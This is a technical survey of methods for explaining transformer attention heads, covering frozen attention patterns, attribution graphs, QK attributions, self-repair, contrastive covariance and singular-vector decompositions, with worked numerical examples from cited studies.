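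The gap between 70% and 99.92% comes mostly from a weakness in the test. The models do attend to larger numbers and copy them, but the proof has to assume that everything outside this description behaves as badly as possible. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the QK table. The table is very close to rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one number for the query and one for the key. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. But simplifying each of the matrices that produce it, and assuming their errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee useless. The errors don't actually build up like this, but nobody has found a short explanation of why.

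The guarantees still reflect the quality of the explanation to some extent. Models whose QK tables were closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same kind. Although the OV table's function is just to copy, its behaviour was surprisingly hard to bound, and the team found no computationally efficient way to do it without multiplying out the matrices in full.

### Extending the proofs to features

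*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that later proofs covered small models trained on modular addition and other group operations, but that researchers had to write each proof by hand. It proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε before a layer, the error afterwards is at most

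Kε + t

where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error made in that layer. Repeating this for every layer gives a bound for the whole model. But if K were 3, for example, four layers could magnify the initial error 81 times. In the main test model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but useless for the whole network.

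For attention, the work has got as far as splitting up the scores. It divides each activation into the average for its position in the text and a part specific to the current text, which the crosscoder describes with features. Multiplying out the query and key gives four terms, as in the earlier split with a single average for all positions:

| Query | Key | What the term captures |
|---|---|---|
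| Average | Average | Attention that depends only on position, such as a preference for recent tokens |
| Average | Specific | Tokens that attract attention whatever the query is |
| Specific | Average | An effect that is usually similar for every key, so the softmax mostly cancels it |
| Specific | Specific | Matches between the contents of the two positions |

Because the average here varies with position, the first term no longer cancels, and it shows how far back the head tends to look. The last term is a sum over pairs of features. In one example, a single pair contributed far more than any other, which suggests that a proof might only need to consider a few pairs. One example is weak evidence, however, and even with an exact account of the scores, a proof would still have to bound the softmax. There is also no method yet for the OV circuit or layer normalisation.

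## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

A proof about an attention head has to bound the softmax for every possible input. Researchers who only want to explain what a model did on one text can avoid this by freezing the attention pattern, which means running the model, recording the attention weights it computes and treating them as constants.

Elhage and colleagues proposed the procedure as a thought experiment, to justify studying OV and QK circuits separately:

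1. Run the model on a text and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again, using the recorded patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys.

Rerunning a model on the same text with its attention patterns frozen gives the same output. But each weight A_ij is now a constant, so a head's output, Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Doubling one of those vectors doubles its contribution, and the contributions add up. In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. If the model has layer normalisation, this also requires freezing each standard deviation σ.

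### Tracing a feature back through a head

Linearity makes it easy to work out where a feature came from. Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on an attention layer's output has a feature with encoder direction u. Before the autoencoder's own activation function, and leaving its bias aside, the feature's value at position i is

Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · u^T W_OV^h x_j

Each term belongs to one head h and one key position j. For example, if head h gives position j a weight of 0.8 and u^T W_OV x_j is 5, position j contributes 4 through head h. This calculation is called direct feature attribution. One can trace the contribution further back by writing x_j as a sum of earlier features and multiplying out again.

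*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses the same formula to connect transcoder features at different positions. In one test, the researchers tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without seeing any of the text that activates it. They traced its inputs to a semicolon at the current position and to a surname, a year and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the examples that activated it most confirmed this. They did not need to explain why the heads attended to the surname or the year.

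### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this idea to whole models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to all later MLP outputs. They drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes include the prompt's tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another.

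To make every edge a linear effect, they froze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. If a source feature has activation a_s and writes direction d_s, and a target feature reads direction u_t, the edge between them is

a_s · u_t^T (Σ_p π_p) d_s

Leaving aside that the source writes at several layers, the sum covers every path p from source to target through attention heads and the residual stream. The matrix π_p is the product of A^h_ij W_OV^h for each head on the path, and a step along the residual stream leaves it unchanged. The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from any bias, so the graph accounts for each feature's activity without an arbitrary rule for dividing credit.

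The graph includes the transcoder's errors as separate nodes. With these corrections and the frozen values, the replacement reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on the chosen prompt. Without them, the replacement using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of a set of test prompts. The exact match therefore doesn't show that the replacement works in the same way as the model.

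### Why the head attended there

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate what these graphs miss with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the list of options, partly through a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, so a model that always chose the second option could have much the same graph.

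The missing step is in the QK circuits, which direct attention to the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the team could only guess how they affect attention. Kamath and colleagues later returned to this example with QK attributions, which split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

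The graph omits even the mechanism of induction, which researchers understood in 2021. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could be seen as a step backwards, and that the limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

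A token that matters only through attention may hardly appear in a graph. In another example, the research model gets the first letter, "N", of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and completes the rest. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

The graph also doesn't show which heads carry an edge, because it adds up all the paths between two features. Researchers can keep this information even when they freeze attention patterns. The transcoder method calculates a separate contribution for each head, and later work by Kamath and colleagues divides each edge among heads.

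### Changing a feature also moves the pattern

A frozen pattern is correct for the recorded text, but it can give the wrong answer about what would happen if the text or a feature were different. Take the head that helps to predict "English" after "speaks", with "Vancouver" scoring 3, "Montreal" scoring 4 and four fillers scoring 0. Suppose we replace "Montreal" with a fifth filler:

| Effect of full attention to "Montreal" on "English" | Original output | New output, frozen pattern | New output, recomputed pattern |
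|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.44 | +0.26 | +0.80 |
| 0 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.80 |

In the first row, the frozen calculation captures just over half of the change. It removes what "Montreal" writes but doesn't restore the attention that "Vancouver" lost to "Montreal". In the second row, "Montreal" writes nothing, so the frozen calculation shows no effect, even though replacing "Montreal" triples the output.

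The same thing happens with composition. If the first "Aunt" in the example above became "Uncle", an induction head would no longer find a match for the second "Aunt". With a frozen pattern, the head would still attend to "Sally" and copy it.

When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the real model to check their graphs, they kept the attention patterns frozen there too, so their experiments can miss these mistakes. They point out that such an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because it measures the same linear effect that the edge describes. It can test whether effects continue as expected through further features. For instance, if the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, the experiment can test whether suppressing A also reduces C.

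These indirect predictions did fairly well. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. In a broader test, changes to the replacement model and to the real model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew much larger over further layers. Both models had frozen attention patterns in that test, so it doesn't measure the error from freezing them.

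### Self-repair

Self-repair also complicates interventions, as when backup heads took over from the name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

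In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on another text and compared the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in the logit itself. For example, if a head's direct effect falls by 2 but the logit falls by only 1.2, later components have made up the other 0.8. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was imperfect and varied between texts.

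Some of this repair works through attention. When the name movers are ablated, for instance, the copy-suppression head L10H7 attends less to "Mary" and so lowers the "Mary" logit less. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and one other suppressing head accounted for 39% of the self-repair after this ablation. Freezing the attention patterns would hide this kind of repair, because L10H7 would keep attending to "Mary" as before.

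Other components compensate too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL. Of this, 0.51 came from heads and MLP layers that were neither ablated nor identified as copy suppressors. The rest came from weaker copy suppression and the final normalisation step. The 0.51 figure covers both heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't show how much of the repair depended on changed attention.

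Backup components are easy to miss in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one mattered. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups for the name movers ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much more they mattered after three name movers had been removed.

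Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on when something breaks. They respond to an earlier signal all the time, and ablation only reveals it. To test this, they varied the signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones in four models, instead of simply removing it. Let λ be 1 at its normal value, 0 when the distinction is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component to the model's answer is then approximately

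E(λ) = b + γλ

where b is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a "counterweight", whose contribution grows as the signal weakens. For example, with b = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes nothing in the normal model but 2 when the signal is gone. This could explain why backups look unimportant until the main heads are removed.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the names circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate values of λ fairly well. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. However, the team had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, and the response levelled off when they pushed the signal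 beyond full reversal.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair may be easier to predict than it seemed, because the response already exists in the intact model. But they measured that response with the attention patterns free to change, so a graph with frozen patterns would leave out any part of it that depends on those changes.

### When freezing does little harm

The best defence of freezing attention patterns is that it isolates the OV half of the problem, which is useful in itself. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the attribution graph shows one path to "basketball" from the words about sport and another from Jordan's name. These paths explain much of the answer without an account of attention. But Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on examples where attention wasn't central, so their successes don't show how often attention can be left out of the explanation.

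Researchers can study the OV and QK circuits separately in a one-layer model. In a deeper model, heads compose, so anyone who studies a later QK circuit with the earlier attention patterns held fixed must also explain those patterns.

For interventions, one can work out when freezing is safe. Suppose changing a feature shifts the score of position j by a small amount δ_j. If v_j is the effect of attending fully to that position and o is the head's current output, the frozen calculation misses a change of about

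Σ_j A_j δ_j (v_j − o)

Freezing the attention pattern loses nothing if every score shifts by the same amount, because the softmax cancels the shift. It loses little if the positions that receive attention all have similar effects, or if one position receives almost all the attention. In the latter case, a large change in the relative scores can still move attention elsewhere, even if a small one would not.

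*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) applies the first condition to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering the queries changes attention only if the resulting shift in scores differs between keys. Stronger steering more often drew attention away from tokens the model needed for other tasks.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores at their unsteered values and found that steering performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families, so most of the steering effect went through the OV circuits.

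*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found the opposite in Ouro, a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times. On a task that requires following a chain of eight links, the model got 251 of 256 answers right with steering and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. Keeping the steering but restoring the unsteered patterns reduced the score to zero.

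## Can attention scores be explained by pairs of features?

Freezing an attention pattern leaves unexplained why a head attended where it did, which requires explaining the attention scores. Each score is the product of a query-side vector, the matrix W_QK and a key-side vector, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of query-side and key-side features.

### Multiplying out a score

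Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream just before an attention layer. At query position i, it gives

x_i = Σ_m f_m d_m + c + e_i

where f_m is the activation of feature m, d_m is its direction, c is the autoencoder's bias and e_i is the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The key position j has its own activations g_n and error e_j. Leaving aside normalisation and rotary encoding, the score becomes

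s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n · d_m^T W_QK d_n

\+ Σ_m f_m · d_m^T W_QK c + Σ_n g_n · c^T W_QK d_n + c^T W_QK c

\+ e_i^T W_QK x_j + (x_i − e_i)^T W_QK e_j

The first line has a term for every pair of active features, the second has the bias terms, and the third has the error terms. The sum is exact because the error terms include whatever the features don't capture. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) splits scores in a similar way, using separate dictionaries for a head's queries and keys.

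For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Suppose that a head at the second "Mary" attends to the earlier "Sue", and that two features are active on each side. With made-up numbers, the contributions to the score might be:

| Query side (activation) | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) | Key: bias | Key: error |
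|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (1) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first entry is 3.0, the product of the two activations, 2 and 3, and a parameter entry of 0.5. The 16 terms add up to 6.9, and the four feature pairs contribute 5.1 of that. The key-side bias is the same at every position, so the 0.4 in its column is added to every key's score and cancels in the softmax.

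Real tables are much bigger. With 100 active features on each side, a single score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms.

One can decompose the difference between two scores in the same way by replacing x_j with the difference between the two key-side vectors, which removes everything the keys share. McDougall and colleagues did this for the copy-suppression head L10H7, to see why it attends more to the indirect object than to the subject. They decomposed the difference by model component (such as an MLP layer or an earlier head) instead of by feature. They also separated the part of the query along the unembedding direction from the rest because, on their account, this part should matter.

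### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer to compute the terms for any head and list them by size, each with a description of its two features. They explain the method for attention without rotary encoding but expect it to extend to all common architectures. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix with rotary encoding and biases.

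A list of feature pairs is useful only for the heads that matter to the model's answer. To find these heads, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carry it. This is hard when an edge spans several layers, because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers.

With an SAE at every layer, each edge connects only adjacent layers, so it can pass through several heads side by side but never through a chain of them. For a source feature with activation a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature with activation a_t and direction v_t, the loading of head h is

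a_s a_t · v_t^T W_OV^h v_s · A^h_ts

where A^h_ts is the weight that the target's position gives to the source's position. For example, with activations of 2 and 1.5, an OV entry of 0.4 and an attention weight of 0.8, the loading is 0.96. A head with the same OV entry but an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.12. The rest of the edge passes through the MLP layer or directly along the residual stream.

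The team also tried breaking up the paths by using SAEs on the output of each attention layer, and by replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. Residual-stream SAEs avoid this, but they lose an advantage of the earlier graphs, in which transcoders made the effects through MLP layers linear. The new graphs use gradients for these effects, which may hold only for the prompt at hand.

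### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

The attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt didn't show why Haiku attended to "Sally". The QK attributions of the heads with high loadings suggest it did so because these heads attend both to names in general and specifically to names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3–10% of heads with the highest loadings and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Because the change affected only the QK circuits, this result is much better evidence about attention than experiments with frozen patterns. They had to change many heads, probably because of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

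In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head first copies information about "Aunt" to "Sally". In this example, the relevant heads' scores came mostly from "first name" features at the query and "title before a name" features at the key, such as those active on "Aunt" or "Mr.". This can't be the whole explanation, because a text may contain several titles and the heads should attend to the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

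In the "Mary Sue" prompt, more than one pair of features contributes substantially to the attention score. "Mary" at the query matches "token after 'Mary'" at the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" matches itself, while the other two combinations contribute little. If the table of contributions had rank one, the products of its two diagonals would be equal, but in the example above they are 3.0 × 1.6 = 4.8 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The table therefore has rank at least two, so a single query direction paired with a single key direction could not produce it.

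The query-side bias also contributes through general features of names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query. Even with this addition, Kamath and colleagues call their picture a dramatic oversimplification. Researchers working on HeadVis, a later Anthropic tool for inspecting heads, used the same method on a head that matches rhyming sounds instead of repeated tokens.

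### Choosing an answer

QK attributions also support some guesses that researchers could not test with the earlier graphs. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku outputs "grand" (big). The heads that turn "small" into "large" respond to "opposite" features at the query and adjective features at the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted words such as "faible" (weak) instead.

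In the question about when World War II ended, the heads that attend to option B respond to features that mark a correct answer. Part of this response comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating that the model has to pick an option strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B's tokens, sometimes while also adding them to A's or C's, and report that the results support it.

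But this does not explain how the model had already identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that it combined features for the year with features for the end of the war. The team could not trace this part further because error nodes hide most of the inputs from other tokens.

Correct-answer features also can't be the only way models answer such questions. When the options come before the question, the causal mask hides the question from the option tokens, so they can't carry a feature marking the right answer. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* makes this argument and compares options-first with question-first prompts in Llama 3 models. The heads with the largest direct effects suggest a similar mechanism in both, though the post acknowledges that its list of heads could miss indirect effects and that two different mechanisms could use the same heads.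 The post gives good reason not to generalise from one prompt, but it doesn't refute the account of Haiku.

### Is the banana yellow?

The most surprising case is the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares that with the colour in the question, as one might expect.

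They found instead two groups of heads that can attend from the colour to "banana". A match between "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention scores of "concordance heads" and lowers those of "discordance heads", while "red" and "banana" features have the opposite effect. Concordance heads output a signal that the property is plausible, and discordance heads output a signal that the statement is discordant. Later layers turn these signals into "Yes" or "No".

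These heads read fairly generic features from "banana", and the differences in those features between the two prompts don't explain the different answers. The answer depends on which heads attend, so the OV circuits alone can't explain it.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of one head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may respond to matches in different aspects of a statement, and that a "Yes" may require all of these matches, while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

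The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the query at "23" has features for numbers that are five apart, and these match the "5". Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses the effects on the concordance and discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_QK also tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. This eigenvalue result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the SAE, but it is unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check.

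### Why the other positions lost

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues found interesting cases of inhibition by computing attributions for every position, including negative attributions. However, they have no automatic way to find the important ones. With 10,000 terms per score, a query that can attend to 1,000 tokens has about 10 million terms to search. Later methods try to take the softmax into account.

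### Learning which pairs matter

Ge and colleagues had already computed QK attributions for heads in the names circuit of GPT-2 small in 2024. They did not need head loadings because Wang and colleagues had identified those heads by hand.

In the same year, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to find a short list of pairs that works for all texts. They argue that ordinary SAEs waste capacity on attention, because much of the variation in queries and keys only affects scores so low that the softmax turns them into almost nothing. Their method has two steps:

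1. Train one sparse dictionary for queries and one for keys, mainly to reproduce the model's attention pattern instead of the exact query and key vectors.
2. Compute a table with an entry for every query feature, key feature and head, then train a mask that sets as many entries as possible to zero while keeping the attention pattern close to the original.

They did this for three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. The full table for one layer has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 = 69 million entries, and the mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of them.

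This overstates how selective the mask is, because 80–95% of the features in both dictionaries never activate. Only about 170,000 to 2.8 million entries could therefore have any effect, and the mask kept roughly 1–30% of those. Even so, a few thousand pairs per head is far fewer than one would expect from the size of the dictionaries.

Wynroe and Sharkey replaced the model's attention patterns with the reconstructed ones and recovered almost all of the performance lost by setting the patterns to zero. However, they note that zeroing the patterns does fairly little damage, which makes it a lenient baseline.

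Some of the pairs make sense, though many other features and pairs remained opaque. In both L10H7 and a name mover, the pair that contributed most to attention on names had a key feature for names. Other query features, including one active on titles, also matched that key feature and affected the name mover to different degrees. This may help explain why the model has several name movers. Another query feature, active on a large share of tokens, matched a key feature active only on the beginning-of-text token. It seems to direct heads' attention to their sink, so sinks may not depend on biases alone.

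### Finding subspaces without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid dictionaries altogether. The researcher names a property, such as belonging to the same category, and collects examples where the query and key match in this property and others where they don't:

1. For matching examples, average the products of query and key vectors to get a matrix C⁺ = E[q k^T].
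2. Do the same for mismatched examples to get C⁻, keeping everything else the same where possible.
3. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻, in which the effects of other properties should cancel.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes ΔC as a sum of pairs of query and key directions ordered by strength, and keep enough pairs to account for 99% of its squared size.

For example, suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and that only the first represents the property of interest. The product of the first coordinates is 1 in matching examples and −1 in mismatched examples, while the other products average zero in both cases. ΔC therefore has a 2 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere, which correctly gives one direction for queries and one for keys.

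Lee and colleagues tested the method on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties, each with a known number of dimensions. The method recovered the right numbers as long as the head had enough dimensions to fit both properties together. When they swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both properties, all the attention moved from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

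If the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it split each property into smaller independent parts. A single feature, as a researcher defines it, may therefore be several features in the model.

The method was first applied to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out list items of a requested category. For each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, it found one query direction and one key direction. Swapping the keys' components along the key directions shifted much, but not all, of the attention to an item from the wrong category, so these heads also use other information.

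The second case used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box contains one of them, such as the jam. A head could find the answer from the jam's position in the list or from the word "jam" itself. Position in the list took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either component alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

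With these subspaces, Lee and colleagues can split a query into parts for order and identity, plus a remainder, and calculate how much each contributes to an attention score. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one they remove first. In one example, part of the query pushed attention towards a wrong box, which might go unnoticed in the attention weights. The remainder's contribution is the share of the score that order and identity leave unexplained, but the method doesn't show what the remainder contains.

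### Scoring pairs from the parameters alone

One can compute the entry d_m^T W_QK d_n without running the model, as Friedman and colleagues did for their pair scores. *Attention-Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* does this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, ignoring rotary encoding. The values in head 7 often come in blocks of four, like this one:

| Query feature | Key: conditional phrases | Key: performance metrics |
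|---|---|---|
| Conditional phrases | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| Performance metrics | −0.324 | 0.322 |

The products of this table's two diagonals are almost equal (both about 0.106), so the table is close to rank one, unlike the one for "Mary Sue". A single direction could produce all four values if the two features lie on opposite sides of it. Counting pairs can therefore make a head look more complicated than it is, here as if it had two rules for matching features and two for keeping them apart. The post also finds the QK tables harder to interpret than the OV tables.

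*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) scores all pairs of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A Gemma dictionary has 16,384 features, which gives 268 million pairs per head. To simulate competition between keys, the paper applies a softmax to each query feature's scores with all the key features. It calls a feature a query specialist if ten keys get over 95% of its simulated attention in at least one head, and a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it over 25% of their simulated attention on average.

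In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are weak evidence about real attention because the simulated softmax includes every feature in the dictionary, although only a few are active in any text. The simulation also normalises each feature as if it were alone in the residual stream. Liu and Deng show that skipping this normalisation hardly changes the ranking of features by total score, but the thresholds also depend on how large the scores are.

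Their interventions are more convincing. They removed individual features from the texts that activated them most, and compared the effect with removing a control, a non-specialist feature of similar length at the same position. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed attention in the predicted head more than removing its control did, and the typical change was at least 43 times as large. For key hubs, the figure was 88–98%, although the typical change in average attention from later tokens was at most 0.003. These tests confirm that the parameters can identify features that affect attention in a given head, but they don't test whether a feature's highest-scoring partner is the one it interacts with in real text.

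### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Dictionary | What it leaves out | Size of the description | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | An SAE at each layer | Error terms, listed separately for each score | All pairs of active features | One prompt |
| Sparse mask | Two trained for each layer | The difference between the real and reconstructed patterns | 25,000–51,000 pairs per layer | Ordinary text, tested in three layers of a small model |
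| Contrastive covariance | None, but needs examples of a named property | The part of the query outside the chosen subspaces | A few subspaces per head | Prompts of the same type |
| Scores from parameters | An existing SAE | SAE errors and how often features occur together | 268 million pairs per head in Gemma | Any text in principle, but individual pairs untested |

QK attribution is the best of these for explaining why a head attended where it did in a particular text, because it uses the features that were active there and keeps the errors visible. But its results don't necessarily apply to other prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect a head to have only the role they observed. The parameter entries stay the same across prompts, but their importance depends on which features are active. For example, an entry of 0.5 contributes 3.0 when the activations are 2 and 3, and nothing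 when either feature is inactive.

Contrastive covariance tests a proposed explanation most directly, because Lee and colleagues move attention by changing only the relevant part of the keys. Their order subspace also worked for objects they had not used to find it. However, a researcher has to think of the property first, so the method would not have revealed concordance heads to anyone who didn't already suspect they existed.

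Only the sparse mask is meant to produce a short list of pairs that covers everything a layer's heads do on ordinary text. It is hard to scale, mainly because training has to start from the full table. With Gemma's 16,384 features on each side and 16 heads, that table would have 4.3 billion entries per layer, about 62 times as many as in GPT-2 small.

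## Can the pattern after softmax be explained?

A pair of features that adds 3 to the attention score of "Vancouver" may raise its attention weight a lot or not at all, depending on how much the same pair adds to the other tokens' scores. To explain the pattern after softmax, a method has to compare each score with the others, divide up the attention weight itself, or learn features that reproduce it.

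### Comparing a score with its competitors

One way to compare a score with its competitors is to centre it, by subtracting the average of all the query's scores. The centred score is

s_ij − s̄_i = x_i^T W_QK (x_j − x̄_i)

where x̄_i is the average of the vectors at all the positions the query can see (leaving out rotary encoding and biases). A feature that is equally active at every position drops out, however large its term in the original score.

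Lee calls the table of centred scores the "energy field" and shows that each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of an attention weight to the geometric mean of all the query's weights. In the text with "Vancouver" and four fillers, the centred score of "Vancouver" is 2.4, so its weight is e^2.4, or about 11, times the geometric mean.

Lee then used a singular value decomposition to measure how complicated these tables are. For texts of 256 tokens in three small models, the 20 strongest components captured 98% of the variance on average, although a 64-dimensional head could need up to 65. Keeping the 20 largest entries in each row captured only 54%. Excluding the scores that the causal mask hides lowers the 98% to 92%.

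This summarizes the scores well but could summarize the pattern poorly because, as Lee acknowledges, softmax amplifies errors at the positions with the most attention. For example, an error of 1 in a score of −8 barely changes the pattern, while the same error in one of the two highest scores can shift much of the attention.

Lee's main finding is that key vectors within a text have similar lengths. The largest squared length was typically about 1.5 times the average, across 5,888 sets of keys in 16 models. Lee suggests monitoring this ratio during training to detect heads that collapse onto fixed positions. But this monitoring would miss ordinary attention sinks, whose keys get high scores because of their direction and can be shorter than average. In one Llama head that Lee plots, the first token has an average centred score of 6.1, even though the ratio was at most 5 in every Llama head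 tested.

Some researchers use relative attention instead, which subtracts the average score of the other positions. This is the centred score multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of visible positions. It is always positive when a position gets more than the uniform weight of 1/n, but it can also be positive when a position gets almost nothing. Suppose "Vancouver" scores 3, four fillers score 0 and one competitor scores more than "Vancouver":

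| Competitor's score | Relative attention on "Vancouver" | Weight on "Vancouver" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.002 |

The average counts the competitor as one position among five, while softmax gives it nearly all the attention. Comparing "Vancouver" with the competitor alone gives −1 in the first row and −6 in the second, but this explains only that one choice.

### Singular vectors as features

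A relative score still has to be split into parts that someone can interpret. One approach takes the parts from the parameters, by applying a singular value decomposition to W_QK itself:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

Each term pairs one query direction u_k with one key direction v_k and has strength σ_k. The query directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions. A 64-dimensional head has at most 64 terms. The relative attention on position j is therefore the sum of at most 64 numbers, σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · (x_j − x̄)), where x̄ is now the average over the other positions.

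*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that a few of these terms usually account for most of a score, and uses them to trace communication between GPT-2's heads in the names task. This would make sense if singular vectors were features, but that would be surprising, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and a model with more features than dimensions can't make all its features perpendicular.

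Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model in which they could see the features. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and recover them, while an attention head learned to attend when one chosen feature was present at the query and another at the key. After training, the head had one large singular value. The corresponding query direction lined up with the first feature and the key direction with the second, and the other 18 features had become perpendicular to both. The result also held with 100 features in 50 dimensions, when the head had to respond to 20 different pairs.

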